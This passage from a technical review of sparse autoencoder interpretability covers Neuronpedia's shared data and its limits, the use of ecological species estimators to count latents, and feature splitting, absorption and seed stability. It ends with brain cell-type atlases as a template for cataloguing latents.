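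DeepDecipher offered stored results about neurons, while Neuronpedia also runs many of its models, so visitors can try to refute a label immediately. Laboratories' own browsers can cover private models, as Anthropic's pages for Claude 3 Sonnet do, but readers of those pages have to rely on the examples that Anthropic chose to publish. For open models, Anthropic has increasingly put its tools on Neuronpedia.

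### What sharing brings and what it risks

Because the data are public and have common addresses, people can build on each other's work without repeating expensive runs. Karne tested labels that Neuronpedia had already generated, and Meng and colleagues compared their own method's labels with Neuronpedia's. A volunteer, Melissa Wessel, built a tool that displays any two latents side by side. Sharing also helps people find mistakes. Chen could find the flaw in the scoring tests only because Neuronpedia had stored the individual answers.

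The same arrangement makes many projects depend on a few people. In early 2024 Lin wrote that he did "100% of the coding" and worked more than 70 hours a week. Several others now contribute. Decode Research, which operates the site, also maintains SAELens, a common tool for using dictionaries, so a problem at Decode could affect both. Public code and exports reduce this risk, though a private copy starts with an empty database and needs its own computing power to test text or steer a model.

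Quality control is uneven. Neuronpedia's terms don't guarantee that anything on the site will work "perfectly or even correctly". OpenAI's Python model carries a warning that researchers should be careful because nobody has fully validated the work. Some labels for Gemma Scope 2 were still missing when the site announced it. Chen found many stored scoring runs for only one SAE, from GPT-2 small. Only 12 of the first 1,200 latents in a Gemma 2 dictionary had any. Most labels therefore appear in the same format as the tested ones but have had no comparable test. For 112 of 1,001 GPT-2 runs, the score on the website differed from the one Chen calculated from the stored answers, although the averages were close, at 0.845 and 0.838.

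What Neuronpedia hosts also influences what people study. Of the 40 models on the home page, 18 are versions of Google's Gemma and 12 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Each of the 14 SAEs in the June 2026 list covers a single layer of its model, usually near the middle. Karne could compute activations for every layer of Gemma 3 27B but tested labels at only four, because Neuronpedia had labels for only those. In June, Lin and Chanin polled readers about which models to add, but such a poll mostly reaches people who already use the site.

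## Estimating how many features a network has

Nobody knows how many features the networks behind Neuronpedia's latents have, although the latents themselves can be counted. Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many species live in a forest but have seen only some of them. They estimate the number of unseen species from how often they have seen each known one.

### Estimating unseen species

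A species accumulation curve plots the number of species found against the number of animals caught. It rises steeply at first, when nearly every animal belongs to a new species, and flattens once collectors mostly catch species they already have. A flat curve doesn't prove the list is complete, since some species may be too rare to have turned up.

The best clues to the missing species are the ones that collectors have seen only once or twice. *A New Estimator for the Number of Species in a Population* (2008) explains that species seen at least twice already have a fairly reliable frequency, while those seen once probably resemble the ones nobody has seen. A common estimate based on this idea is Chao1:

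estimated total = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here S is the number of species seen, f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If collectors have found 1,000 species, 200 of them once and 100 of them twice, the estimate is 1,000 + 40,000/200 = 1,200.

The formula assumes that the number of times a species appears in the sample follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. The chance of missing the species is then e^−λ, the chance of seeing it once is λe^−λ, and the chance of seeing it twice is ½λ²e^−λ. If every species has the same λ, the number missed is f₁²/(2f₂), apart from chance variation. If some species are rarer than others, the number missed is usually higher, so Chao1 is best treated as a minimum.

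The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next animal caught will belong to a new species as f₁/n, where n is the number of animals caught so far. If the collectors caught 10,000 animals, the chance is 200/10,000, or 2%. Their list then covers about 98% of the animals in the forest but, according to Chao1, at most five sixths of the species.

The naturalist Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years in the early 1940s. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016, *Estimating the number of unseen species*). Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer with the sum 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …, which comes to 75. This is consistent with Chao1, which gives at least 94 unseen species in total.

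The Good–Toulmin formula multiplies the number of species caught i times by tⁱ, where t is the amount of new trapping relative to the old. It works well up to t = 1 but soon becomes unreliable beyond that. Corbet caught six species 15 times, so for four more years of trapping (t = 2), that term alone would be 6 × 2¹⁵, or nearly 200,000. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that smoothed versions of the formula work for t up to roughly the logarithm of the number of observations, and that no method can do much better. Going from ten million observations to ten billion raises that logarithm only from 16 to 23. Estimating the total number of species also requires an assumption about how rare a species can be, because otherwise there could always be more that are too rare to show up.

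### From butterflies to latents

Unlike a butterfly, which belongs to one species, a text activates many latents. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, studied samples that each contain many features, such as human genomes with their genetic variants. Their estimate also has the form f₁/n, but n is now the number of samples and f₁ the number of features that occur in exactly one of them. The result is the expected number of new features in the next sample, which can be more than 1. If 1,000 texts contain 3,000 features that each occur in only one text, the next text should contain about three new features. Geneticists can use the estimate to decide when sequencing more genomes would find too few new variants to justify the cost.

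No published study appears to have applied these estimators to the features inside a network, though a few have applied them to what language models write. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to name mathematical theorems, checked the answers against reference works and merged different names for the same theorem. ChatGPT-4o named fewer theorems than ChatGPT-3.5 (702 against 868) but had a higher estimated total (1,189 against 1,064). These totals are for a sample 100 times larger than the 600,000 answers requested, which is well beyond the factor of about 13, the logarithm of 600,000, that Orlitsky and colleagues' guarantee usefully covers. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) also uses f₁/n and Chao's estimator to judge how much repeated sampling for a task has missed.

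The same calculation would be easy to do for latents. In a made-up example, researchers run 5,000 texts through a dictionary of 16,384 latents and find that 12,000 latents are active in at least one text, 900 in exactly one and 600 in exactly two. Chao1 gives 12,000 + 900²/(2 × 600) = 12,675 latents, and the estimate for texts gives 900/5,000, or 0.18 new latents in the next text.

This would reasonably estimate how many of the dictionary's latents ever become active on this kind of text. It would not estimate how many features the network has, because the researchers set the dictionary's size at 16,384 latents before training began. More text can't reveal a feature that has no latent in the way that more trapping can reveal an unknown species of butterfly.

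The sample also violates the statistical assumptions, because a hundred tokens from an article about one bridge are not independent sightings. Taking one token per article would solve that problem, but latents also depend on one another. Ayed and colleagues assume that each feature occurs independently of the rest, whereas absorption can stop the bridge latent from firing when a more specific latent fires instead.

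A count of latents can also include the same feature several times. One San Francisco latent became eleven in Claude's largest dictionary, although the network was the same. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that latents that are active very often tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions and together reconstruct a single direction. A latent's activity can't be negative, so the dictionary needs two latents for what might be one feature with positive and negative values.

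Chao1 depends most on the rare latents, which may be the least trustworthy. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) ranked the latents in OpenAI's public dictionaries by how often they were active. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which the thousandth item is about a tenth as common as the hundredth. However, latents beyond about rank 20,000 were rarer than the law predicts. Ayonrinde suggests that rarely active latents get little training, which makes them less useful and therefore even less active. If so, the numbers of latents seen once and twice, which Chao1 uses, partly reflect a training problem.

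### Which concepts have a latent

Templeton and colleagues started with concepts and looked for their latents. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt that named a concept, such as the physicist Richard Feynman, and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote a label for each, and a person judged whether the label was specific to the concept. A label about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while one with "especially" in place of "such as" just passed.

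By this test, the largest dictionary had no latents for about 40% of the London boroughs, although Claude could name dozens of streets in many boroughs.

To find out what determines whether a concept has a latent, Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They compared the results with how often each name occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. The frequencies are approximate because, for example, a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb.

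Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of alive latents, those active at least once in a test on ten million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share alive | Latents alive (N) | 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
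| 4 million | 35% dead, 65% alive | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 35% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by N, the results for the three dictionaries fell on nearly the same S-shaped curve. They infer that a dictionary would need about a billion living latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. This extrapolates to more than 80 times the size of the largest dictionary they tested, and all three dictionaries came from one layer of one model.

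A dictionary of a billion latents for Gemma 2 9B would have about 7 trillion parameters, nearly 800 times as many as the model. If each latent needs a fixed number of examples, Templeton and colleagues expect the training text required to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found slower growth in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents for GPT-4, and the text needed to finish training grew as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so ten times the latents took about 4.5 times the text. They add that the text can't keep growing more slowly than the number of latents forever, because each latent would eventually get almost no examples.

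### The argument for a hundred times more

Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's July 2024 research update that most features may be too rare for anyone to find. The largest dictionary for Claude had about 13 million working latents by his count, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude has also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city, and there must be at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood. Olah concluded that there are probably at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary contains, or over a billion. He compared the missing features to dark matter because they would make up most of the network's features but be practically invisible.

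The argument shows that Claude knows far more than the dictionary has labels for, but not that each thing Claude knows has its own feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Similarly, a network with 1,000 features for places and 1,000 for types of business could represent a million combinations. Claude must store somewhere what it knows about a particular coffee shop, but its middle layer need not have a separate direction for that shop.

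Two results do suggest that existing dictionaries are incomplete, though neither supports a particular total. The dictionaries gained latents for rarer concepts each time they grew, with no sign of running out. Larger models also seem to contain more features, since Gao and colleagues needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error on larger models in the GPT-4 family.

### When more latents find few new features

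Making a dictionary larger might be an inefficient way to find the missing features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, built a mathematical model of how an SAE divides its latents among features. They rank features from the most common to the rarest and assume that the i-th feature occurs with a frequency of

pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

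A higher α means that frequency falls faster with rank. If feature i gets nᵢ latents, it leaves a loss of L(nᵢ) whenever it occurs. The best dictionary of N latents makes the total

p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + p₃L(n₃) + …

as small as possible. The model assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features lie at right angles. Real dictionaries break both assumptions, as the researchers acknowledge.

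If every feature is either present or absent, one latent is enough for each. The best dictionary of N latents then covers the N most common features, so the number of features discovered, D(N), equals N. This fits the finding that Claude's dictionaries cover common concepts first.

The outcome can be very different if some features are continuous. A feature for the time of day, for instance, might take any value around a circle rather than being only present or absent. Researchers call such a feature a manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that each added latent could cover a shorter arc. The loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents.

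They describe this gradual improvement with L(n) = n^−β, where a small β means that extra latents help only a little but keep helping. Suppose β is 0.1 and a continuous feature that occurs in a tenth of all tokens already has 1,000 latents. One more would lower the total loss by about

0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000^−1.1 = 0.000005

A latent for an undiscovered feature that occurs once in a million tokens would lower it by at most 0.000001. The best dictionary would therefore have a 1,001st latent for the common feature and none for the rare one.

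When all features follow the same loss curve, the best allocation is

nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

If α is less than β, γ is below 1 and the latents spread out over ever more features. D(N) then grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, the most common features each keep a roughly fixed share of the latents, however large the dictionary gets. The last feature to get a latent is the one for which nᵢ has fallen to about 1, which gives

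D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73. Ten times as many latents then find only 5.4 times as many features, and a hundred times as many latents find 29 times as many.

A single continuous feature can cause this. In a simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature continuous and all the others on-or-off. When β was much lower than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, because nearly all the remaining latents went to the continuous one.

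They don't know whether real SAEs behave like this, because nobody has reliable values for α and β. One way to estimate α is to assume that latents correspond to features and measure how quickly their frequencies fall with rank. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries the slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, which Michaud and colleagues read as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their formula the slope should be −(1+α), so α would be between −0.43 and −0.26. Taken literally, that would put these dictionaries in the harmless case, where discovery keeps up with size. Ayonrinde's GPT-2 dictionaries had a slope of about −1, which would put α near zero. None of these values is reliable, since splitting a common feature among many latents would also change the slope.

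The evidence on β is more encouraging for dictionary builders. The slow improvement appeared for circles and spheres whose points were all the same distance from the centre, with a β of about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. In a real network, a feature can probably vary in strength, which changes the point's distance from the centre. When the researchers added this variation, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension.

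They also looked in real dictionaries for signs that latents were dividing up one continuous feature. Such latents should point in almost the same direction as their neighbours, but few latents for one layer of Gemma 2 2B did. Some Gemma Scope dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the dictionary they examined closely, those neighbours were dead. A dictionary for the image network InceptionV1 had many more close neighbours, though these could be duplicates.

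### What the reconstruction misses

Another possible clue is the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, which was up to 35% of the variance for Claude. If all of it came from missing features, the size of the error would indicate roughly how much remained to be found. Researchers call this error "dark matter" too, although it isn't the same as Olah's rare features.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the error looks like missing features. They reasoned that if x contains a feature in a certain direction and the dictionary lacks it, a linear function of x should predict the resulting error. They fitted such functions for SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The functions predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs.

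The predictable half shrank as dictionaries grew, which would be expected if it contained features that larger dictionaries learn. In the middle layers of the Gemma 2 models, the other half stayed about the same size at a given sparsity, across dictionaries whose widths differed by more than a factor of ten. In some other layers it shrank slightly.

Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each half separately. The SAE for the unpredictable half left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and a language model's labels for its latents were about five percentage points less accurate. These differences are modest, but they are in the same direction as the effect of width. Leaving out the unpredictable half worsened the language model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it can't be dismissed as harmless noise.

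OpenAI's results for GPT-4 are consistent with this. Gao and colleagues got a much better description of how error falls as the dictionary grows when they allowed for some error that never disappears. They suggest that the activations may contain some other kind of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress. Unexplained variance is therefore a poor guide to the number of missing features. A dictionary could contain every feature and still leave some error, or it could lack a huge number of features with almost no extra error if those features were rare enough.

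### Whether there is a number to find

Continuous features make it unclear what to count. Suppose a network arranges the days of the week around a circle. This could count as one two-dimensional feature or as seven features, one for each day. Olah notes in the same update that the representation seems to be continuous if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Every point on the circle then has its own direction and meaning, so counting directions would give an infinite number.

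How well a dictionary reconstructs activations doesn't show which count is right. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have one latent for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active latent, but it would show nothing about the network's structure.

One response is to measure something that has a definite value. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate a number of "effective features" from each latent's share pᵢ of the total activity:

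F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If k latents are equally active, F is k. In the earlier made-up text about a bridge, three latents had activities of 4, 2 and 1, so their shares were 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and F was about 2.6. Ecologists use the same formula to measure diversity. In toy networks where the true amount of superposition was known, Bereska and colleagues found that their measure correlated with it at 0.94.

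The measure is useful for comparing networks, but rare features barely affect it. If 0.1% of the activity of 10,000 equally active latents shifted to a million new ones, F would rise only to about 10,130. The measure therefore can't be used to test Olah's claim that rare features are the vast majority.

A count can still have a clear meaning if it comes with a limit on rarity and a rule for continuous features. Estimates of the number of species also need a rarity limit. The Claude study comes close to giving such a limit for one type of concept. Its largest dictionary probably has a latent for a city or an animal if the name makes up more than one in 12 million tokens. Anyone with access to the model could check that claim on a new list of names, which nobody can do for a claim that Claude has a billion features.

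## Whether different runs find the same features

A count of features means little if another team, training its own dictionary on the same network, would find different ones. Researchers have tested this by retraining dictionaries with a different number of latents, different text, or only a different random starting point. Latents that reappear after such changes probably reflect the network, while the rest may be due more to how the dictionary was trained.

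### Splitting and absorption

The eleven San Francisco latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet came from feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting with an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, latent 7112 responds to words that begin with a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 to words that begin with a capital "L". A classifier that used both latents recognised words beginning with L clearly better than one that used a single latent, whereas for the letter N a second latent hardly helped. Splitting of this kind does little harm, because both entries are accurate and easy to find.

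Absorption is worse because the entry looks right. Latent 6510 in a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B seems to respond to words that start with S. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of activating words that start with S) and recall (the share of words starting with S that activate the latent), is 0.81 out of 1. But the latent is inactive on "short", although the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and its variants, activates instead.

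To test whether latent 1085 was representing the first letter of "short" in place of latent 6510, Chanin and colleagues trained a separate classifier to get a direction for "starts with S". Latent 1085 aligns with this direction about a fifth as strongly as latent 6510 does, but it is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Switching off latent 1085 hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of latent 1085's direction, switching it off had little effect.

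Absorption lets the SAE use one fewer active latent, so the sparsity penalty encourages it, as in the earlier bridge example. In a toy network with four independent features, an SAE recovered all four. When one feature instead occurred only together with another, the latent for the broader feature stopped responding wherever the narrower feature was present. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries.

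### Changing only the random seed

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Each had 32,768 latents and learned from the activations of the same MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

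Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs latents one-to-one across two dictionaries to maximize their average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

Only 42% of the latents in the Pythia dictionary passed the test for a match across seeds, compared with 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even when nine dictionaries were trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

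Some of these unmatched latents had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a detection test, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was 0.10. A good label therefore doesn't show that another run would find the same latent, and any one run probably misses some meaningful ones.

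Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in other runs. About 52% of latents had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. Switching off a group of stable latents damaged the reconstruction much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents tended to respond to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments.

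As a control, the researchers in the same study also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automated labels could still score well, as in the work by Heap and colleagues, but few of the latents reappeared with a new seed. So recurrence, unlike a plausible label, is evidence of something in the trained network.

A latent that doesn't recur can also reflect something real. Suppose a network uses a plane of directions. One run might place latents at 0° and 90° in that plane, and another at 60° and 150°. The latent at 0° is 60° from the nearest one in the other run, a cosine of 0.5, so it counts as unmatched although both runs found the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the unstable latents of one run lay largely in the same subspace as those of another. In an artificial dataset with 20 features confined to a plane, latents for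 those features recurred only about a quarter of the time, while latents for the 80 unconfined features nearly always did. They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent. The circles that Michaud and colleagues studied would be similarly ambiguous, because two runs could divide a circle at different points.

### Latents that come apart

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a dictionary of the right size could give a definitive list of the network's parts. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members don't break down further).

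"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by training SAEs of eight sizes on one layer of GPT-2 and moving latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method it calls stitching. If adding a latent improved the reconstruction, the latent supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the dictionary was now representing the same thing twice, and the new latent could replace its older counterparts. The dictionary with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in the one with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, not just coarser.

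Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and two would be active for a blue square. It could instead have nine, one for each combination, and only one would be active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent dictionary, even though "blue square" is a combination of blue and square.

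They then trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents, to see whether those directions were themselves sums of simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

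This is good evidence that latents share components, but weaker evidence that the network represents Einstein by combining them. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include a component specific to Einstein. The stitching result is harder to dismiss.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a definitive list may exist after all. They start from a postulate: every vector f(x) that the model produces for a text x is a sum of fixed directions,

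f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

with at most K of the M activities zᵢ(x) above zero. The directions must also be distinct enough that the sum determines the activities. If the texts cover the possible combinations of features richly enough, they prove, no other dictionary can reproduce every vector exactly while always using fewer than K latents. A dictionary with fewer than M latents would need at least 2K of them for some texts. They call the features in the original dictionary atomic.

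Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents one word for the pair. This saves a word until the person has to describe a tree somewhere else, which takes a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better once the two don't always appear together.

Real dictionaries are much too small to hold every atom. The recovery principle concerns what they learn instead. Rank the atoms from most to least common and let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active. A nearly optimal dictionary of m latents, trained with the right sparsity, recovers atom i if

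pᵢ ≥ C(pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M)

where C is a constant. In other words, an atom is safe if it is common enough compared with everything the dictionary has no room for. Larger dictionaries leave less out, so they keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If frequency falls with the square of the rank, a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed only about ten times as many atoms, though simulated dictionaries recovered far more than the theorem promises.

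Peng and colleagues tested the theory on dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. If the principle holds, latents in small dictionaries should persist in larger ones. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match at every larger size. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text should also overlap where the same features are common in both collections. Between 26% and 59% of their directions matched, compared with a median of 1% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most.

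The most surprising prediction is that broad features lost to splitting should return. The table tracks the latent that best detects words beginning with "a" and shows, for each two-letter beginning, the share of words it detects.

| Latents in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

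In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" activate on most of those words instead. The largest has both the narrow latents and a broad one. But the larger dictionaries also allowed up to 128 latents to be active at once, instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the small dictionaries too, the dip disappeared, so the tight sparsity limit was probably the main cause of the splitting.

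These tests used two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. Neither is a chat model. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream, which most public dictionaries describe.

### How both sides can be right

Peng and colleagues also changed the seed, and their results show why the two literatures sound so different:

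| Latents in dictionary | Matched with a new seed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of latents that match across runs falls as the dictionary grows, as Paulo and Belrose also found, but the number of matched latents keeps rising. A wide dictionary can therefore contain more reproducible entries than a narrow one, even though any given entry is less likely to be reproducible.

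Much of what Leask and colleagues found also fits the recovery principle, which predicts that small dictionaries will miss features and that badly chosen sparsity will produce mixtures. The disagreement is over whether larger dictionaries would eventually separate the mixtures into a stable set of atoms. Peng and colleagues use the latents of their largest dictionary as proxies for atoms, but they compared seeds only up to 32,768 latents. Nearly half the latents at that size had no match, so many of the proxies might not recur across seeds either.

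Some of the spread in the figures comes from the matching rule. A cosine threshold of 0.7 accepts directions up to about 46° apart, which is very close in a space of thousands of dimensions but far from identical. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on 50 million and 500 million tokens. For 83% of latents, the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on the partner, but only 29% also reached a cosine of 0.7. Agreement on a partner is too lenient a test by itself. In another comparison from the same study, the two pairings agreed on matching a latent labelled as medical topics with one labelled as mathematical expressions and code.

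The share of latents found to be stable also depends on which latents are counted. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Pythia 70M with three seeds. With 64 latents active at once, 64% of all latents were stable, but with 256 active, 3% were. Most latents in the dictionaries with 256 active were almost never active, and about 16% of the rest were stable.

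Greater **sparsity** can make latents more stable across runs without making them correct. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 80, the share of stable latents fell from 62% to 50%. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used artificial data built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to five active latents mixed several features into every latent. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit, so training favoured the mixed latents. Two runs with the same limit could well learn similar mixtures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use are too sparse.

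In their seed experiments, Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the training data in the same order across seeds. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes matches easier to find, so features found by fully independent teams might match less often.

### Making dictionaries more stable

More training helps only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Changing the type of SAE helps more. At similar sparsity, 81% of latents were stable in an SAE with the older penalty on total activity, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE. But the older type explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89%.

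Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling the latents of SAEs from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. The method requires training several dictionaries to publish one, which would take a lot of compute for a suite the size of Gemma Scope.

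Other groups change the training. Fel and colleagues tie each direction to typical examples from the data, and Wang and colleagues impose an order on the latents, somewhat as Matryoshka training does. Cho and colleagues train on text that the model itself generated. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) examines constraints on the SAE's weights. All of these methods still require a test for agreement, since a constraint can make runs agree simply by limiting the possible solutions.

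Predicting which latents will recur takes less compute. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on six statistics from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable latent, it ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated directions to be the reliable ones. They tested only TopK dictionaries for small models. If the method also works on larger models, a feature page could display a stability estimate next to the label.

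### Citing a latent

A full citation of the "starts with S" latent would be "latent 6510 in the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59". The L0 is necessary because Google released several SAEs of the same width for that layer, and latent 6510 is different in each.

Anyone who trains a new dictionary should report the seed, partly because it affects how strong the evidence is when two published dictionaries match. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent runs.

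The citation is enough for a claim about the dictionary, such as "this latent is active on words that start with S". A researcher who claims that Gemma itself has such a feature should also check whether the latent reappears when the dictionary is trained with another seed, and state the rule and threshold used to match latents.

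## Brain cell-type atlases as a template

Neuroscientists who catalogue types of brain cell also have to work out whether another team would find the same types. Catalogues of latents mostly lack the methods that neuroscientists have developed for checking, naming and revising their entries.

### How a cell census works

The cells in an animal carry nearly the same genes but use different ones. When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of that gene. Counting the copies from every gene gives a list of numbers called the cell's expression profile, which is similar to the activation vector of a network's layer.

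Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) used such profiles to map the whole adult mouse brain in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*. Most of them worked at the Allen Institute in Seattle, and the atlas was part of a US research programme, the BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network. They sliced brains, cut out regions and soaked the pieces in an enzyme that loosens tissue. They then separated the cells by pushing the pieces through narrower and narrower pipettes. They tagged each cell's RNA with a molecular barcode so that they could sequence thousands of cells together and still tell which RNA came from which cell.

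This produced about 7 million profiles from 317 mice, and the team kept about 4 million. Many of the discarded profiles came from damaged cells or from "doublets", pairs of cells that ended up with the same barcode. Doublets are especially misleading because they can look like a new cell type with properties of both cells.

A program then grouped cells with similar profiles and repeated the process within each group. It stopped splitting when two clusters no longer differed clearly in at least eight genes. If a gene is active in a share p of the cells in one cluster and a smaller share q in the other, one condition for a clear difference was

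(p − q) / p > 0.7

A gene active in 80% of the cells in one cluster and 20% of those in the other scores 0.75 and passes, but if it is active in 30% of the other cluster, its score drops to about 0.63 and it fails. The gene also had to be active in at least 40% or 50% of the cells in the first cluster, depending on the sequencing kit.

The final atlas groups 5,322 clusters into 1,201 supertypes, 338 subclasses and 34 classes. A computer built this hierarchy from the activity of transcription factors (genes that control other genes), and the researchers adjusted a small part by hand.

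Separating the cells destroys the information about where they were, so the team also used MERFISH, a method that counts RNA from selected genes inside thin slices of brain. They chose 500 genes that together distinguish the clusters, measured about 4.3 million cells in 59 slices of one brain, and assigned each cell to the cluster it matched best. They then aligned the slices with the Allen Common Coordinate Framework, a standard three-dimensional mouse brain whose coordinates refer to the same place in every mouse.

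### Human brains and the work of 2026

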